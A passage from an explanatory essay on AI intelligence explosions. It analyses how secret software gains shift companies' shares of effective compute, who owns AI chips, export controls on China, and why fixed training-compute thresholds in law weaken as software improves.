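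But the chip loop may reach its limits sooner. Forethought expects only about a hundredfold improvement from the current kind of chip, and the rest of the millionfold gain would need something fundamentally different. At past returns, a hundredfold improvement would take only 2.5 times as much cumulative research as the world has done so far. The high returns are therefore better evidence about the next hundredfold than about anything beyond it.

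If software progress slows, hardware can drive further progress. In a scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call bumpy, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then stalls. Every chip made afterwards still runs the better software, so if the stock of chips keeps growing 3.3× a year, effective compute does too. AI also works on chip research, and hardware growth eventually accelerates. In their gradual scenario, software and chip technology aren't enough to speed up progress, which starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and accelerates as robots build more factories. In their rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips before software progress noticeably slows.

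A slow software loop would therefore delay an explosion and change who takes part in it, but wouldn't rule one out.

### How a private software gain changes a company's share

A software improvement can run on existing chips, but a company that keeps it secret can use it only on the chips the company owns or rents.

Suppose everyone's software is equally efficient, and a company controls 20 of the world's 100 units of AI compute. It then makes its software four times as efficient and keeps the improvement secret. Its chips now provide 80 units of effective compute, and everyone else's still provide 80, so its share of effective compute rises from 20% to 50%. The world's total rises by only 60%, to 160 units.

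In general, if a company starts with a share *s* and improves its software by a factor *g* while everyone else stands still, its new share is

*gs* / (*gs* + 1 − *s*)

To reach 50% with hardware alone, the company would have to add 60 units, equal to 60% of the world's AI compute. Its share would rise much more slowly if it grew at the rate of the leading developers. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's stock triples, so they need two and a half years to double their share.

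A fourfold lead in software is still large. If software improves 3× a year, it puts the leader about 15 months ahead of everyone else, or seven months at Ho's estimate of 10× a year.

### Who has the chips

No AI developer appears to have had as much as 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five largest used for research, training and serving customers. The last column divides these estimates by the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably in operation.

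| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Approximate share of working compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% to 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% to 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% to 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% to 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% to 5% |

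If OpenAI had kept a fourfold software gain to itself, it would have had between 33% and 40% of effective compute. OpenAI couldn't have put all of that into research, because about half of its compute in 2025 went to serving customers.

Chip ownership differs a lot from chip use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or a quarter of the world's total. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which is why DeepMind's share is much smaller. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Anthropic rents most of its chips from Amazon and from Google, which is also a competitor.

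If a developer that rents its chips gets ahead, the chips' owners might refuse to rent it more, or charge much more for them. But a developer that gets four times as much work out of each chip can also afford to pay more than its rivals, so a lead in software could turn into a larger share of the hardware.

The leading developers' shares of AI compute are probably rising. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing 3× a year. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* that Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two companies to control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028. He expects them to take half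 of all new capacity by the end of 2027. Since new chips do three to five times as much per watt as the previous generation, that half would outperform all the chips already installed combined. Better hardware favours whoever is buying the most chips when it arrives, but better software also runs on existing chips, so it favours the companies that already have the most.

Countries' shares are even more unequal. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026. China received about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

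China's share is lower when measured by ownership instead of location. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or foreign data centres they rent. That is about a million H100-equivalents, slightly less than Anthropic alone was using.

### Whether rivals catch up

The market share example assumes that the company's rivals make no progress. If its method leaked to all of them, all 100 units of the world's compute would become four times as productive, and the company's share would return to 20%.

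Good ideas do spread between competitors. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan described how Z.ai and other Chinese laboratories adopted the sparse attention method that DeepSeek had developed to save computation and memory. Rivals could read about this method because DeepSeek had published it, so the example doesn't show how quickly they could discover an idea that a company keeps secret. The finding that developers differ by up to 61× in the compute they need for the same ability suggests that some large differences persist, although the gaps between the leaders are probably much smaller.

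How much a leak helps rivals depends on how long the leak takes relative to the pace of progress. The table shows what share of effective compute a company with 20% of the world's chips would hold if everyone else's software were a fixed number of months behind.

| Rivals' delay | Software improves 3× a year | Software improves 10× a year | Software doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 22% | 23% | 33% |
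| 3 months | 25% | 31% | 67% |
| 6 months | 30% | 44% | 94% |
| 9 months | 36% | 58% | 99% |

If software improves 3× a year, a nine-month lead doesn't give the company a majority. If software doubles every month, a two-month lead is enough to give it half. Acceleration makes secrecy more valuable for the same reason that it makes the hardware lag more important. Rivals who need six months to hire somebody, work out the method and train a new model are slightly behind in normal times, but far behind in an explosion.

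The delay might shrink too, because a rival's AI researchers could rediscover an idea quickly, especially if they knew it existed, and stolen model weights would spread faster than any paper. But the leader would have more reason to keep secrets, and could use its models internally without showing customers what they can do. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

A company with a dominant share of effective compute also may not have a dominant share of useful ability. If progress comes mainly from running more copies of similar models, its rivals can still do the same things on a smaller scale. But if new models can do things that earlier ones couldn't, rivals without them may be unable to compete at all on some tasks, however many chips they have.

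### Concentration of power

In a software intelligence explosion, the owners of existing chips and the best algorithms would have most of the power. Forethought thinks it would most likely happen in the United States, and that one country or even one company could pull far ahead if it were large enough.

An AI-technology explosion would involve more people. Its leaders would still control the algorithms and the chips, but they would need new chips, which would give some influence to companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would also spread power across mining, construction and energy. China and the Gulf states would have better chances there, because they can expand industry quickly and have fewer regulatory obstacles. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill say this might favour authoritarian countries in general.

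If whoever has the best AI needs more chips, they must rely on outside manufacturers and wait for production, which gives governments time to notice and intervene. A company that needs only a better algorithm avoids this check, at least until software progress slows down. If the company already has a decisive advantage by then, the check constrains it less.

### Export controls on chips

American export controls limit how many advanced chips China can buy, but they can't directly limit the efficiency of Chinese software. If software is equally efficient in both countries, each doubling of that efficiency leaves the ratio of their effective compute unchanged.

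The size of America's compute advantage over China is uncertain. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about 9 to 1. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts it at about 7 to 1, and the lead of American models at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also says the gap between models may be up to nine months, and points to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to catch up during 2025, but argued that America's larger stock of chips mattered more than the models' scores.

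Parrack agrees that compute is America's real advantage, and expects it to become more valuable as AI improves. More chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, as well as more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. On this view, the United States could slow frontier development without losing its lead.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. On the ownership figures, a pooled Chinese project would have had about as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, so the 9-to-1 ratio greatly overstates the advantage of any one American company. China could also cancel a 9-to-1 disadvantage in chips with software nine times as efficient. If software efficiency tripled every year, that would take a two-year lead, but if it doubled every month, a lead of just over three months would be enough. The country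 with more chips is more likely to get such a lead, because it can run more research, but its advantage is less secure than in normal times.

Export controls also have to come early. They reduce the supply of new chips, so they could have little effect on an explosion that was over in a few months. The outcome would then depend on how many chips each side had at the start, and controls imposed early enough could make a large difference to that number. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei can use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

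Anthropic argues that export controls protect a substantial lead in compute for democracies. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion because the controls hold back its Chinese competitors, but the figures on compute are broadly consistent with it. If AI progress came to depend on building factories and power stations quickly, China's industrial strength would matter more and a lead in existing chips would matter less. The case for controls is therefore strongest if most progress comes from software.

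US controls have spread from chips to the equipment for making them, and then to cloud services that let foreign customers use chips remotely, according to American Action Forum. In 2026 the Trump administration also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Restricting access to models makes sense if software multiplies what a rival can do with whatever hardware it has.

Chinese models can also run on chips that their developers don't control. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that America's cloud infrastructure gives these models a platform to spread. Their developers gain users and influence, but can't redirect the chips to their own research.

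### Warning time

A build-up of hardware is hard to hide. Analysts can count chip sales, read company accounts and photograph data centres from space. But if a company improved its software on chips it already had, none of these methods would show that its AI was suddenly getting better. Outsiders would have to learn of the improvement from the models' performance, the company's staff or required reports.

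Sandberg worried in 2010 that a takeoff with a large hardware overhang would leave societies unprepared. Developers would have little time to make the AI safe, and the advantage of moving first would tempt them to take risks. He suggested preparing institutions in advance. He also mentioned deliberately slowing the improvement of chips, but doubted anyone would want to do that. He noted that people have little incentive to maintain expensive protections against an event that seems unlikely.

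The overhang creates a problem for proposals to slow AI down. If governments paused software research for two years but let chip production continue at its recent pace, research would restart with 11 times as much computing power. The pause might still be worthwhile, because it would give safety researchers two more years. But progress could be more sudden after the pause. Pausing chip production as well would avoid this.

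### Legal thresholds stated in computation

Some AI rules, including the European Union's AI Act, use the amount of computation in a training run to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Computation is easy to define, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But a fixed threshold counts physical computation, and software progress steadily reduces the amount needed for a dangerous ability.

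Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that a worrying ability currently takes that much compute to reach. If software improves 3× a year, a developer can reach the same ability with about 10²⁵ FLOP after two years, and the law no longer applies. At 10× a year, this tenfold drop in compute takes one year, and if software doubles every month, it takes a little over three months.

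The threshold would continue to cover the most advanced models as long as developers kept making their training runs larger. Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and that the highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In normal times, the models that a fixed threshold misses are mostly later ones that do the same things with less computation.

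During a software explosion, even the most advanced models could escape rules that apply only above a set amount of training computation. With a fixed stock of chips, training runs would stop growing, and developers in a hurry might shorten them. A company could then train a far more capable model with less computation than it used for its previous one.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold as software improved, but they would need to know how fast it was improving, and published estimates differ widely. A low threshold would also cover many harmless models. Enforcement would be difficult too, because about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no figure for training compute. Rules based on what a model can do, or on how much compute a company controls in total, would be less sensitive to software progress within a single training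 run. But tests can miss some abilities, and a company's total compute wouldn't reveal a sudden improvement in its software.
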